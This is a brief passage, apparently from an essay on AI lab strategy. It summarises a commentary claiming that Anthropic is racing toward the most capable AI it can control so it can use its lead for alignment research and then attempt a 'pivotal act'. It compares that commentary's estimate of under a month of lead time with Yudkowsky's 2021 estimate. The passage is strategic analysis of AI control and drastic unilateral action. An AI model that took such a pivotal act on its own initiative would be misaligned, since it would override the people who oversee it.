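They might also have too little time to use it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is in effect racing to the most capable AI it can control, planning to use its lead for alignment research and then gamble on a pivotal act. On this reading, Anthropic's unstated plan is the remedy that MIRI gave up. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, whereas Yudkowsky, describing the original plan in 2021, thought the leading groups would have between three months and two years in the best case.
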